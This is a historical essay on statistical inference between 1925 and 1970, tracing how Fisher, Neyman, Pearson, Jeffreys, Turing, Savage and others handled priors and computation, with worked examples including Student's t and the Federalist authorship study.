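Fisher (1925) wrote *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* for biologists who wanted to test their own laboratory results. In the first chapter he stated that inverse probability "is founded upon an error, and must be wholly rejected", and declined to go into the controversy. The book's tests use the exact distributions of quantities calculated from samples. Mathematicians had only recently worked out most of these distributions.

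The book still lacked a replacement for the Bayesian statement that an unknown probably lies within a certain range. Fisher (1930) supplied one, the fiducial argument, in *Inverse Probability*. His example was a correlation of r = 0.99 in a sample of only four pairs of observations. Fisher's formula of 1915 gives the distribution of r over repeated samples for any value of ρ, the true correlation in the population. If ρ is 0.765, r exceeds 0.99 in 5% of samples, and if ρ is smaller, it does so less often. Fisher's method therefore takes 0.765 as a lower limit for ρ. A limit calculated this way from each sample will be above the true ρ in exactly one sample in twenty, whatever ρ is.

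Fisher then wrote that ρ has, in this sense, a probability of 1 in 20 of being less than 0.765, whatever one assumed beforehand. He acknowledged that some prior would give the same event an inverse probability of 10%. In his view the two figures did not conflict, because the Bayesian figure covers only samples in which r is 0.99, while the fiducial figure covers all samples. Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, finds the original version of the fiducial argument virtually indistinguishable from Neyman's confidence intervals.

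Fisher also argued that inverse probability had lasted so long because its critics had "put forward nothing to replace it as a rational theory of learning by experience". More than seventy years later, Fienberg reached much the same conclusion about the nineteenth century.

### Tests as rules of behaviour

Egon Pearson worked in his father's laboratory in London and was unsure what justified the tests that everyone there used. In late 1926 he wrote to Neyman, a Polish mathematician, about the problem. In their obituary of Neyman, Kendall, Bartlett and Page quote him as recalling that he had not noticed it before Pearson's letter.

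Neyman and Pearson took inverse probability seriously in their first joint paper, *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* (1928). They described two ways to judge whether a sample came from a given population. One is to ask how probable the sample would be if it had come from that population, and the other is to start from the sample and ask how probable the population is. They chose the first as the more customary, partly because of a common tendency to view inverse probability "with suspicion". They also included solutions by the inverse method, which they thought some readers might consider more logical.

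Neyman and Pearson developed a theory of testing that did not use inverse probability. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they looked for rules of behaviour that would keep a person from being wrong too often in the long run, having given up hope of learning from a test whether a particular hypothesis is true. They proposed fixing the risk of rejecting a true hypothesis and then making the risk of accepting a false one as small as possible.

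Neyman and Pearson proved that the best test between two hypotheses rejects the first when the data are sufficiently more probable under the second. If a coin is either fair or lands heads with probability 0.8, the best test rejects fairness when there are many heads. With ten tosses, a test that rejects at eight or more heads will reject a fair coin 5.5% of the time and detect the biased one 68% of the time. No other test with the same 5.5% risk detects the biased coin more often.

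The calculation needs no prior because it fixes θ at 0.5 to find one risk and at 0.8 to find the other, without averaging over the two values. The risk of rejecting a fair coin is 5.5% whether fair coins are common or rare. But most users want to know what share of the rejected coins were fair, and that depends on how common fair coins are. If 90 coins in every 100 are fair, the rule will reject about five fair coins and seven biased ones, so 42% of its rejections are mistakes. If only 10 in 100 are fair, under 1% are mistakes. Calculating this share requires a prior, and Neyman and Pearson left that question aside.

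Neyman extended the idea to ranges of values in a 1934 paper and set out the full theory in 1937. For every possible value of the parameter, the statistician chooses a set of results that would occur 95% of the time if that value were true, then reports all the values whose sets include the observed result. This range is a 95% confidence interval. Such intervals include the true value in 95% of samples, whatever that value is, so the same rate holds across a career of problems with different true values. Neyman insisted that the 95% describes the method, and he refused to give a probability that any one interval contains the true value.

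Fisher disapproved of Neyman's confidence intervals, although his own argument had pointed toward them. In *The Fiducial Argument in Statistical Inference* (1935), he complained that Neyman's proofs allowed many inconsistent intervals for the same data, because one could build a valid interval from an estimate that ignored some of the information in them. The later example of the chemical that stops a device from failing, where the confidence interval contained only impossible values, shows the same weakness.

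### Student's t and the prior 1/σ

The new methods were practical because Fisher and others had found quantities whose distributions do not depend on nuisance parameters. Return to the five measurements with mean x̄ = 10. Dividing the sum of squared distances by n − 1 and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation s of 2. The standard error of the mean is 2/√5, or 0.894. Define

t = (x̄ − μ) / (s/√n).

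The unknown σ scales the numerator and denominator of this fraction equally, so it cancels. For samples of five, t follows Student's distribution with four degrees of freedom, whatever the values of μ and σ, and 95% of samples give a t between −2.776 and 2.776. Rearranging this inequality gives the interval 10 ± 2.776 × 0.894 for μ, or 7.52 to 12.48.

The Bayesian calculation starts from a uniform prior on μ and a prior proportional to 1/σ. The posterior for both unknowns is proportional to

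σ^(−6) exp(−[16 + 5(μ−10)²]/2σ²).

Integrating over σ has a closed form and leaves

[16 + 5(μ−10)²]^(−5/2),

which is the same Student curve with four degrees of freedom. The central 95% again runs from 7.52 to 12.48, and both statisticians look up 2.776 in the same table.

Fisher's objection about rescaling still applies, because the choice of the prior 1/σ needs a reason. Someone claiming ignorance could instead make the prior uniform in σ or, like Edgeworth, uniform in 1/σ. Both choices give Student curves that are equally easy to integrate. The last column shows how often intervals calculated in the same way would contain the true mean in repeated samples of five.

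| Method | 95% interval for μ | Frequency of containing μ |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t, no prior | 7.52 to 12.48 | 95.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform in σ | 6.71 to 13.29 | 97.9% |
| Bayesian, prior 1/σ | 7.52 to 12.48 | 95.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform in 1/σ | 7.94 to 12.06 | 91.7% |

For these problems, Bayesian calculations took no more work than frequentist ones. The three Bayesian rows differ only because they use different priors, and a frequentist could reasonably say that Student's method gave a single answer without any argument over which prior to use.

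### Analysis of variance on a desk calculator

The same cancellation works for comparing several groups at once. Fisher was chief statistician at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London, where the usual question was whether some treatments of a field yield more than others. Suppose three fertilisers each go on four plots, with these yields:

- A: 20, 22, 19, 23 (total 84)
- B: 24, 26, 25, 25 (total 100)
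- C: 22, 20, 23, 23 (total 88)

A clerk with a calculating machine needs three numbers. The squares of the twelve yields add up to 6,218. The squares of the three fertiliser totals, divided by four, add up to 6,200. The square of the grand total, divided by twelve, is 6,165.33. The variation between fertilisers is 6,200 − 6,165.33, or 34.67, and the variation within them is 6,218 − 6,200, or 18. Dividing each by its degrees of freedom, two and nine, gives 17.33 and 2, and their ratio is 8.67.

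If the fertilisers made no difference, this ratio would have a known distribution, whatever the field's average yield and σ. It would exceed 4.26 in 5% of trials and 8.02 in 1%. Fisher tabulated half the logarithm of the ratio, which he called z, and the published tables reduced the test to some squaring, a few subtractions and one look-up. The average yield and σ are both nuisance parameters, but the analyst did not have to do an integral for either, because mathematicians had already done the integration needed for the tables.

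Fisher wrote in 1922 that statisticians must keep to forms of model "which we know how to handle", or for which the necessary tables exist. Most of the exact results assumed normal errors, for which the Bayesian integrals with flat priors also have closed forms.

### Two means with unequal variances

The agreement between Student's t and the Bayesian calculation ends when the data come from two populations with different standard deviations. Suppose we want to estimate the difference between the means of two normal populations from one sample of each. If both populations have the same σ, a pooled estimate of σ gives another t, and the Bayesian calculation with the prior 1/σ again agrees. If the standard deviations differ, their ratio is a nuisance parameter that does not cancel. Neyman and Pearson gave two formulas for the standard error of the difference in large samples, one for equal and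 one for unequal standard deviations, and left the choice between them to judgment.

W.-V. Behrens proposed a test for the difference between two means in 1929, and Fisher derived it from the fiducial argument in 1935. Each population mean equals its sample mean plus its standard error times a Student t variable. The error in the observed difference is therefore s′t′ − st, where s and s′ are the standard errors of the two means. Both standard errors are known once the data are in, so the distribution of this error is known too. A Bayesian who gives each standard deviation its own 1/σ prior obtains the same distribution, because each mean then has a Student posterior.

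In the smallest case, with two measurements in each sample, the 95% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 12.7 times the sum of the two standard errors. For the Bayesian, the probability that this interval contains the true difference is exactly 95%. In repeated samples, how often such intervals contain the true difference depends on the unknown ratio of the two standard deviations. They contain it 95% of the time if one population hardly varies at all, but 99.6% of the time if the standard deviations are equal. Neyman's standard was 95% whatever the ratio, so by that standard the interval is much too wide in some cases, while by Fisher's and the Bayesian's it is right. The discrepancy shrinks as the samples grow, and Fisher doubted that his exact test would often differ much from the approximate ones in ordinary use.

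The Behrens–Fisher distribution was harder to tabulate than Student's t. A table of t needs one column for each sample size, but the Behrens–Fisher distribution depends on both sample sizes and on the ratio of the standard errors, so it "requires a table of triple entry". Fisher met the same difficulty when he treated the means of several groups as draws from a population with its own unknown variance, an early form of what statisticians now call a hierarchical model. In these problems the labour of calculation held back Fisher's method and the Bayesian one equally.

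### Jeffreys

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist at Cambridge, developed inverse probability further than anyone else in these years. He took probability to be a reasonable degree of belief, which can apply to a scientific theory or a fixed constant. In his 1931 book *Scientific Inference* he worked backwards from Student's distribution to the prior that would produce it, 1/σ. Ernest Lhoste had published the same prior in 1923 in the French artillery journal *Revue d'artillerie*. Lhoste reasoned that a person who knows nothing about σ knows nothing about 1/σ either, so the prior should have the same form for both.

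The prior 1/σ meets that condition. If τ = σⁿ for any nonzero n, then dτ/τ = n dσ/σ, so the two differ only by a constant factor. The prior spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of σ, and it therefore gives the same answer whether one measures spread by the standard deviation, its square or its reciprocal. The prior's total area is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, but the posterior for the five measurements is.

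Jeffreys and Fisher argued in print from 1932 to 1934, chiefly over the meaning of probability and the fiducial argument. Neither based his case on the difficulty of calculation. At a meeting in 1935, according to Aldrich, Jeffreys asked where Fisher had found the idea that inverse probability assumes a population of populations. Fisher pointed to Bayes's table, on which the throw of one ball fixes the chance for all later throws. Jeffreys was not persuaded, and they returned to the question in their letters of 1938.

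Jeffreys set out his system in 1939 in *Theory of Probability*, which appeared in a series of monographs on physics. In 1946 he answered Fisher's objection with a general rule that makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data would determine the parameter. Changing the scale from θ to φ multiplies the information by (dθ/dφ)², so its square root changes by the factor that a probability density needs, and the prior describes the same beliefs on every scale. For the coin, the rule gives 1/√(θ(1−θ)), which is uniform in the angle φ that Fisher had used to show that the choice of prior was arbitrary.

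The rule did not end the argument about arbitrariness. Applied to the mean and standard deviation together, it gives the prior 1/σ² and the interval 7.94 to 12.06. Jeffreys thought this unsatisfactory, so he treated the mean separately and kept 1/σ. A critic could say that he chose the rule after seeing the answer it gave.

Jeffreys had no more computing power than his opponents, so he relied on closed forms and on approximations of Laplace's kind. One of his tests, in the form that later editions of the book give, asks whether a mean is zero. He spread the alternative values over a heavy-tailed curve. In a large sample of n observations whose mean lies z standard errors from zero, the odds in favour of zero are then multiplied by approximately

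√(πn/2) e^(−z²/2).

With n = 100 and z = 1.96, the factor is 1.8, which takes a minute to calculate with a table of logarithms. A frequentist testing at the 5% level would be at the threshold for rejecting zero, while Jeffreys would have found slight evidence for it.

Few statisticians learned these methods from Jeffreys. Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian of the next generation, recalled that about six people attended Jeffreys's lectures after the war, and that Jeffreys lectured so badly that all his earlier audiences had given up. Meanwhile, Fisher's handbook went through one edition after another, used by people who had no wish to follow the dispute.

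### Did anyone complain about the sums?

When Fisher, Neyman and Pearson explained why they left inverse probability, none of them objected that its integrals were too hard. Most of their remarks on the subject suggest the opposite. Fisher wrote in 1930 that if the prior is known, integrating over the parameters gives "a perfectly definite value" for the probability. Neyman and Pearson wrote in 1928 that the inverse route reaches nearly equivalent tests "by an almost simpler method". They did mention an integral that nobody had yet computed, but it belonged to one of their own sampling tests.

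Fisher came closest to complaining about the computation in 1935, when he considered predicting a further measurement. He observed that inverse probability requires first finding the joint distribution of μ and σ, whereas the fiducial argument gives the answer directly. For the five measurements, both methods give a 95% probability that the sixth lies between 3.92 and 16.08, if the Bayesian uses the prior 1/σ. The Bayesian has to evaluate two more integrals, both of which have closed forms.

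Fisher did not cite laborious computation as an objection to inverse probability. This is some evidence that it was not among his reasons, because he did mention such difficulties elsewhere. In 1912 he objected that fitting curves by least squares led to equations that were "often practically insoluble", and in 1925 he admitted that maximum likelihood could be mathematically difficult. The evidence is weaker for problems with many unknowns, because he had rejected priors on principle and so had no reason to attempt a Bayesian integral in seven dimensions and find that he could not do it.

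The labour of calculation did count against Bayesians who had real prior information. Suppose earlier work suggests that μ is about 9, give or take 1, expressed as a normal prior, with the same vague prior on σ. The product of this normal prior and the Student curve for the five measurements has no closed-form integral. Quadrature with 17 points, half a unit apart, is enough to put the posterior mean at 9.5, and a clerk could do it in an hour. But the next experiment would have a different prior and need another such calculation, while Student's t needed only one entry from a table the laboratory already owned.

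## The Bayesian revival and the problems it could solve, 1940–1970

Between 1940 and 1970, Bayesian methods came back into use first on problems that did not require a new numerical integration for every prior. Codebreakers compared two hypotheses at a time, which takes only multiplication. Teachers of business statistics chose priors that kept the algebra simple. The most ambitious Bayesian study of the period, on who wrote the *Federalist* papers, involved hard integrals and used an approximation in their place.

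### Codebreaking with Bayes factors

The mathematician Alan Turing led the section at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, that attacked the German navy's version of the Enigma cipher machine. Britain kept one of his wartime papers secret until 2012. In it, Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, wrote that nearly all uses of probability in codebreaking depend on Bayes' theorem in this form:

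odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | theory true) / P(data | theory false).

Statisticians now call the ratio at the end the Bayes factor. Turing illustrated it, using invented figures, with a man who had died of an unknown cause. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the odds of heart failure start at 1 to 4. The man died in bed, as do 2/3 of heart-failure victims and 1/4 of other men, which gives a factor of 2.67. His father died of heart failure (2/5 against 1/6, a factor of 2.4), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (1/2 against 1/20, a factor of 10).

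Some problems had thousands of factors, so Turing added logarithms instead of multiplying. His unit, the deciban, is a tenth of a base-10 logarithm. The three facts score 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, and the starting odds score −6.0. The total is 12.1, or odds of about 16 to 1 that the man died of heart failure. The addition is correct only if the facts are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know the cause of death, learning one fact doesn't change the probabilities of the others.

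The naval Enigma used three wheels chosen from eight, giving 336 possible orders. According to Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, the machine that tested these orders took about 20 minutes for each, or 112 hours for all of them. Turing invented a paper method, Banburismus, that could identify the right-hand wheel, which left 42 orders to test, or 14 hours. The method depended on finding stretches of two messages that the Germans had enciphered at the same machine settings. When clerks lined up two such stretches correctly, the letters in matching positions agreed about once in 17 places, because some letters are more common than others. Otherwise they agreed once in 26.

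Each agreement therefore scores 1.85 decibans in favour of an alignment, and each disagreement scores −0.09. If 10 letters agree in an overlap of 100, the total is 18.5 − 8.4, or 10.1 decibans, which multiplies the odds by about 10. But the clerks had up to 50 alignments to try. If one of the 50 is right and all are equally probable beforehand, the prior odds for each are 1 to 49, or −16.9 decibans. Adding the evidence gives −6.8, so the odds are still nearly 5 to 1 against this alignment.

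Enigma messages had at most 200 letters, and under this scoring a correct overlap of that length scores only 4.2 decibans on average. Turing therefore worked out scores for runs of several matching letters, which common words make far more frequent than they would be by chance.

The codebreakers' calculations required no integrals. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, writes in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that the hypotheses were mostly simple ones, for which the Bayes factor is just a ratio of two known probabilities. When a theory had several versions, the codebreakers averaged their factors, weighting each by the probability of its version. If a message has a two-thirds chance of being a type with a factor of 8 and a one-third chance of being a type with a factor of 2, the combined factor is 6. Good also proposed rounding every score to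 the nearest half-deciban, so that most scores had a single digit. In Banks's *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), he reckoned that this must have halved the work of Banburismus.

The codebreakers' priors were mostly uncontroversial, because they could assume that the Germans picked keys more or less at random. Where Turing had no such basis, he guessed. In one example, he imagined three messages in a new cipher, all with V and G as the 17th and 18th letters, and put the prior probability that this was a rule of the cipher at 1 in 5 million. Those messages would raise the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour. Turing noted that the calculation allowed for only two theories, and that there could always be others nobody had suggested.

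Because the scores accumulate, the clerks could stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, developed a test that works in the same way. According to Fienberg, the idea began with a US Navy captain who could often tell long before a trial ended which of two firing procedures was better. Wald also added up logarithms of likelihood ratios, but he took his stopping points from the two risks of error that Neyman and Pearson had defined. If both risks are 5%, sampling stops when the total passes about 12.8 decibans in either direction. Turing's total starts at the prior odds instead of at zero. With prior odds of 1 to 49, evidence worth 12.8 decibans still leaves the odds against the theory, and it takes almost 30 decibans to reach odds of 19 to 1 in favour.

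Nobody could cite the codebreakers' success in the argument over Bayesian inference. Good published a Bayesian book, *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, in 1950, but he disguised the origin of the deciban by comparing it to units of sound, as Zabell shows. Good first said publicly in 1976 that he had worked at Bletchley Park.

### Savage's axioms and de Finetti's theorem

The revival of Bayesian theory in the United States began with Leonard Jimmie Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group as Wald. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage set out axioms for choosing consistently between acts whose results depend on unknown facts. Under one of them, the sure-thing principle, someone who would prefer act A to act B on learning that it will rain, and also on learning that it will not, must prefer A without knowing the weather.

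Savage proved from the axioms that a consistent person acts as if they had a probability for every event and a value for every result, and chose the act with the highest average value. An observer can infer the probabilities from the person's choices. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than if a fair coin lands heads gives rain a probability above one half. This answers the objection that a fixed but unknown quantity cannot have a probability, because a person can bet on it. But the theory does not require two people to agree, since each can be consistent and still start from a different prior.

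Savage was not yet a committed Bayesian. According to Fienberg, Savage used the second part of the book to try to justify Fisher's and other frequentist methods from his axioms, and later recognised that this was futile. Wald, working as a frequentist, had meanwhile given Bayesians another argument by showing that, under certain conditions, the only decision rules worth considering are those that come from some prior, or limits of such rules.

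Savage drew heavily on the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, whose work in the 1930s offered a reply to Fisher's complaint that there is no population of θs. De Finetti started from observable results. A sequence of coin tosses is exchangeable for someone if they give the same probability to every order of the same numbers of heads and tails. For example, they might give two heads a probability of 1/3, two tails 1/3, and each of the two mixed orders 1/6. The tosses are not independent for this person, who learns from the data by raising the probability of a second head from 1/2 to 2/3 after seeing the first.

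De Finetti proved that if someone regards an endless sequence of tosses as exchangeable, their probability for any particular sequence of x heads and y tails must have the form

∫₀¹ θ^x (1−θ)^y p(θ) dθ

for some distribution p(θ). This is a marginal likelihood, and p(θ) is a prior. The prior therefore follows from a judgement about tosses, and nobody has to imagine a population of coins. The theorem does not determine which prior it is. In the nineteenth-century problem of the urn with ten balls, the two rival assumptions about ignorance are both exchangeable, yet they give the last ball very different probabilities of being white.

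### The likelihood principle and its critics

The likelihood principle states that all the information an experiment provides about an unknown is in the likelihood function. Unlike p-values, Bayesian inference satisfies this principle, because the data enter Bayes' theorem only through the likelihood.

The coin that landed heads 7 times in 10 tosses gives a one-sided p-value of 0.172 if the experimenter planned to make 10 tosses. If the plan was instead to stop at the third tail, which came on the tenth toss, the same tosses give a p-value of 0.090 (46/512), the probability that a fair coin lands tails at most twice in the first nine tosses. The likelihood is proportional to θ⁷(1−θ)³ under both plans, so a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives the same probability, 0.887, that the coin favours heads.

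In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two ideas that many frequentists accepted. Sufficiency means that results that differ only in a detail unrelated to the unknown carry the same evidence. Conditionality means that if a random draw decides which of two experiments to perform, the evidence comes only from the one performed. For example, a draw could choose between the two coin-tossing plans. In this combined experiment, seven heads under the first plan and a tenth-toss finish under the second have proportional likelihoods, so by sufficiency they carry the same evidence. By conditionality the draw can be ignored, so the two results also carry the same evidence when each plan is used alone.

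Savage had defended the principle in London in 1959, before a panel that included Egon Pearson, Maurice Bartlett and David Cox. He recalled that when George Barnard, who had invented a sequential test independently of Wald, first explained the principle to him, he was surprised that anyone so brilliant could say something so ridiculous. He said he later could not see how anyone denied it.

Peter Armitage, a medical statistician, objected at the London meeting that an investigator might deliberately keep collecting data until the data counted against a hypothesis, and that anyone who ignored this would be misled. Frequentist tests do have this problem, since someone who tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data will reject a true hypothesis about 19% of the time.

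Bayes factors give some protection against an investigator who stops collecting data when the results look favourable. Good reports that Turing noticed during the war that the average Bayes factor against a true hypothesis is one. This factor can therefore reach 20 in at most 1 case in 20, even if the investigator checks it after every observation. A Bayesian who puts a flat prior on an unlimited range and reports only a 95% interval has no such protection, because the interval will eventually exclude the true value if data collection continues.

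Birnbaum presented his paper to the American Statistical Association in late 1961. In the discussion, Savage predicted that people who accepted the likelihood principle would go on from "that halfway house" to personal probability. Irwin Bross replied that Fisher, Neyman and Pearson had known these ideas in the 1920s and had moved on because scientists could not use them for reporting results. He added that the Bayesians "would like to turn the clock back 150 years". Armitage's and Bross's objections concerned what a scientist may fairly report, and they apply even when the calculation is as easy as the one for the coin.

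### Conjugate priors

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, at Harvard Business School, wanted Bayesian methods that managers could use. Schlaifer had trained as a classical historian, and Raiffa recalled that when the school asked Schlaifer to teach statistics, he read Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, decided that they did not address how to make decisions under uncertainty, and worked out a Bayesian theory. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the idea of the conjugate prior, which keeps the posterior in the same family of distributions.

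Suppose a manager thinks that weekly demand for a product, μ, is about 100 units, and describes this belief with a normal prior whose standard deviation is 15. A survey then gives a reading of 130 with a standard error of 10. The posterior is proportional to the product of two normal curves, so their exponents add:

−½ [(μ − 100)²/225 + (130 − μ)²/100].

The sum of two quadratics in μ is another quadratic, so the posterior is also normal. Its precision, which is one divided by the variance, is the sum of the two precisions:

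1/225 + 1/100 = 0.01444, so the variance is 69.2 and the standard deviation is 8.3.

Its mean is the average of 100 and 130, weighted by precision:

(100/225 + 130/100) / 0.01444 = 120.8.

The manager can now look up any probability in a table of the normal curve. The probability that demand exceeds 125, for example, is 0.31. If a second survey gives 110 with the same error, the posterior from the first survey becomes the new prior, and the same two lines of arithmetic give a mean of 116.4 and a standard deviation of 6.4. The original prior's precision is 0.44 times each survey's, so the manager's initial opinion counts for a little under half as much as one survey.

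Other models have similar rules. With a Beta(a, b) prior for a coin's probability of heads, the posterior after 7 heads and 3 tails is Beta(a+7, b+3). Someone who strongly believes the coin is nearly fair might choose Beta(20, 20), which gives a posterior mean of 0.54 instead of the 0.667 from a uniform prior. For the rate of a rare event, the conjugate prior is the gamma distribution, and the update again adds the observed totals to the prior's two parameters. These rules exist only for models in which a few totals summarise the data, however many observations there are.

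A conjugate prior must have a particular shape. If the survey had given 180 instead of 130, the posterior mean would be 155.4 and the standard deviation still 8.3. The manager would be confident of a figure 3.7 standard deviations from the original opinion and 2.5 standard errors from the survey. Many people would conclude instead that their first opinion had been wrong. A Student prior with three degrees of freedom, which has the same centre and scale but heavier tails, reflects that reaction and gives a mean of about 175, but it needs quadrature. A conjugate prior also cannot easily express the belief that demand will be either very low or very high, since a single normal curve has one peak.

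### Who wrote the *Federalist* papers?

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 anonymous essays in newspapers to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians agree that Hamilton wrote 43, Madison 14 and Jay 5, and that Hamilton and Madison wrote 3 together. Whether Hamilton or Madison wrote the other 12 was disputed. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, used the disputed essays to see how Bayesian methods worked on a large set of real data, because they knew of no published attempt to do this. They published their full account as a book in 1964. Frederick Mosteller had worked with Savage during the war and, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Frederick Mosteller* (2024), led the creation of Harvard's statistics department in 1957. David Wallace was at the University of Chicago.

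Hamilton and Madison's styles are hard to tell apart. In 1941 Mosteller and a colleague counted sentence lengths and found averages of 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. The historian Douglass Adair later pointed out that Hamilton wrote "while" where Madison wrote "whilst". Mosteller and Wallace looked for more such words. They avoided words that depend on the subject, such as "war", in favor of common words like "by", "to" and "of", which were more reliable. The best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

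According to the Mathematical Association of America, the work on the Federalist Papers began by hand, with typed copies of the essays cut into single words for sorting and counting. Mosteller later admitted that he had underestimated how hard it is to count a large number of things, especially slips of paper that a draft can scatter (Cook 2025, *Analyzing the Federalist Papers*). Programmers later wrote software to do the counting. The known writings came to about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison, and the researchers reduced 165 candidate words to 30.

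#### The models

The simplest model was the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events that happen at a steady rate. Suppose Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, and a disputed paper of 2,000 words contains it four times. The probability of that count is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the paper and 0.0153 if Madison did, so the Bayes factor is about 10 to 1 for Madison. In general, for a word that occurs x times in a paper of w thousand words, with rates μ_H and μ_M, the logarithm of the factor in favour of Hamilton is

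x log(μ_H/μ_M) − w(μ_H − μ_M).

Mosteller and Wallace added these logarithms over the 30 words, as Turing's clerks had added decibans.

Some words did not fit the Poisson model. Hamilton's uses of "his", for instance, came in clusters. The researchers therefore also used the negative binomial distribution, which results when an author's rate for a word varies between pieces of writing according to a gamma distribution. An unusually high count is weaker evidence under this model. In one paper by Madison, the word "according" gave log odds of −9.5 with the Poisson model and only −2.5 with the negative binomial.

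#### The priors

The study needed two kinds of prior. The first was the prior odds on who wrote each paper, which Mosteller and Wallace left to the reader. They calculated only the Bayes factor, and hoped it would be large enough to outweigh most differences of opinion. A historian who was 1,000 to 1 sure that Hamilton wrote a paper would be 1,000 to 1 sure that Madison wrote it after seeing a factor of a million in Madison's favour.

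The second was a prior for the authors' rates of using each word. Mosteller and Wallace had picked words because the two authors' counts differed, and some of those differences were luck, so the true rates were probably closer together than the counts suggested. To find out how much closer, they examined 90 common words they had not selected this way and fitted a prior to the differences they found. In the version they preferred for the Poisson model, the prior had roughly the effect of adding ten occurrences of the word to each author's count.

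Hamilton's known writings contained "also" 26 times, or 0.28 times per thousand words, and Madison's contained it 80 times, or 0.70 per thousand. The prior moved these rates closer together, to 0.31 and 0.67. With the adjusted rates, four uses in a 2,000-word paper favour Madison by 11 to 1, compared with 18 to 1 under the unadjusted rates.

#### The integrals they avoided

These figures treat the estimated rates as the true ones. A full Bayesian calculation would average over every possible pair of rates, weighted by their posterior probability. Mosteller and Wallace explain that this generally takes a two-dimensional numerical integration for each word with the Poisson model, and a four-dimensional one with the negative binomial. With 20 points per dimension, the four-dimensional integration would need 160,000 points per word. They used 30 words and 30 versions of the prior, for a total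 of 144 million points, each requiring the probability of a word's counts in the known writings. The Metropolis algorithm, which physicists had published in 1953, could in principle have done such averaging by random sampling, but statisticians took it up for this purpose only decades later.

Mosteller and Wallace instead used the rates at the peak of each word's posterior. They estimated that this exaggerated the log odds by about 15%, and that treating the words as independent exaggerated them by about another 9%.

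The table gives the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of Madison before these corrections. A value of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1, 10 means 22,000 to 1, and 20 means 480 million to 1. Each range covers six versions of the prior.

| Disputed paper | Negative binomial model | Poisson model |
|---|---|---|
| No. 51 | 20.9 to 25.4 | 31.3 to 35.9 |
| No. 55 | 5.5 to 6.4 | 6.6 to 7.6 |
| No. 56 | 8.2 to 9.9 | 10.0 to 11.4 |
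| No. 62 | 16.0 to 17.5 | 25.6 to 28.0 |
| No. 63 | 17.7 to 21.1 | 30.2 to 32.9 |

Madison is more likely than Hamilton to have written each of the 12 disputed *Federalist* papers. After corrections, the odds in Madison's favor are 80 to 1 for No. 55, the weakest case, and 800 to 1 for No. 56. In December 1959, Mosteller still thought No. 54 was closer to Hamilton, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Statistician Identifies Federalist Authors* (1959), but the final negative binomial analysis gave odds of more than 500,000 to 1 for Madison before corrections.

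Changing the prior made much less difference than changing the model. Mosteller and Wallace concluded that critics of Bayesian methods had overemphasized the difficulty of choosing priors, at least where data can guide the choice. They also warned readers not to take the largest odds at face value, because the calculation left out possibilities such as an error in the work or Madison heavily revising essays that Hamilton wrote. TIME's *Madison's Avenue* raised the same doubt, with the example of Madison crossing out every "upon".

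A frequentist analysis gave similar answers. Mosteller and Wallace used half of the papers whose author was known to choose 20 words and their weights, and the other half to check the method. The analysis gave strong evidence that Madison wrote ten of the disputed papers, and slight evidence that he wrote No. 56 and Hamilton wrote No. 55. Mosteller and Wallace thought this analysis weaker than their Bayesian one, partly because of how they had carried it out.

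#### What the study took

TIME reported that Mosteller and Wallace's work lasted three years and used an IBM 7090 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the fastest computers of the day. The money came from the Ford and Rockefeller foundations, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and a Harvard laboratory. Mosteller and Wallace thanked more than 40 people for programming, calculating and other help. Much of this labour went into counting words, which any method would have required.

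Mosteller and Wallace wrote that anyone who goes beyond the simplest uses of Bayes' theorem is soon caught in "a welter of makeshifts and approximations". They saw no prospect of useful exact treatments, and asked for simple Bayesian methods that people could apply without a high-speed computer. They also advised statisticians not to give up standard frequentist methods for the sake of consistency, because those methods readily handled many jobs for which no Bayesian technique was available. Since they had no objection in principle to priors, their account is good evidence that computation was a real obstacle to Bayesian work by the early 1960s.

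### Berkeley and the agricultural schools

American universities created most of their statistics departments after the war, and several employed Bayesians. Savage chaired the department at Chicago during the 1950s and moved in 1964 to Yale, where Frank Anscombe had come the year before to help found a department. George Box helped establish the department at Wisconsin in 1960. Fienberg doubts that the revival would have flourished without such departments.

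But Bayesians were a minority. Fienberg attributes the continued dominance of frequentist statistics in American departments over several decades partly to Neyman, who had moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1938, and his colleagues there. He also attributes it to Fisher's lasting influence on the land-grant universities, state institutions charged with teaching agriculture and engineering. Their statisticians served agricultural researchers, for whom Fisher had designed the analysis of variance.

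Government statisticians had their own reason to remain frequentists. Fienberg (2011), in *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings*, explains that they regarded random selection and repeated sampling as the basis of inference and distrusted statistical models of any kind. An agency that draws its sample at random can work out, without a prior, how often its method would go wrong over all the samples it might have drawn.

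The established methods also had an advantage in computing. Grier (2006), in *The Origins of Statistical Computing*, traces the field to the 1920s and 1930s, when universities and research laboratories began to use punched-card machines for analysis of variance and regression. By the 1960s researchers had decades of experience running these frequentist procedures on machines, while Bayesians were still asking for simple methods of their own.

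## Models with many parameters, 1970–1989

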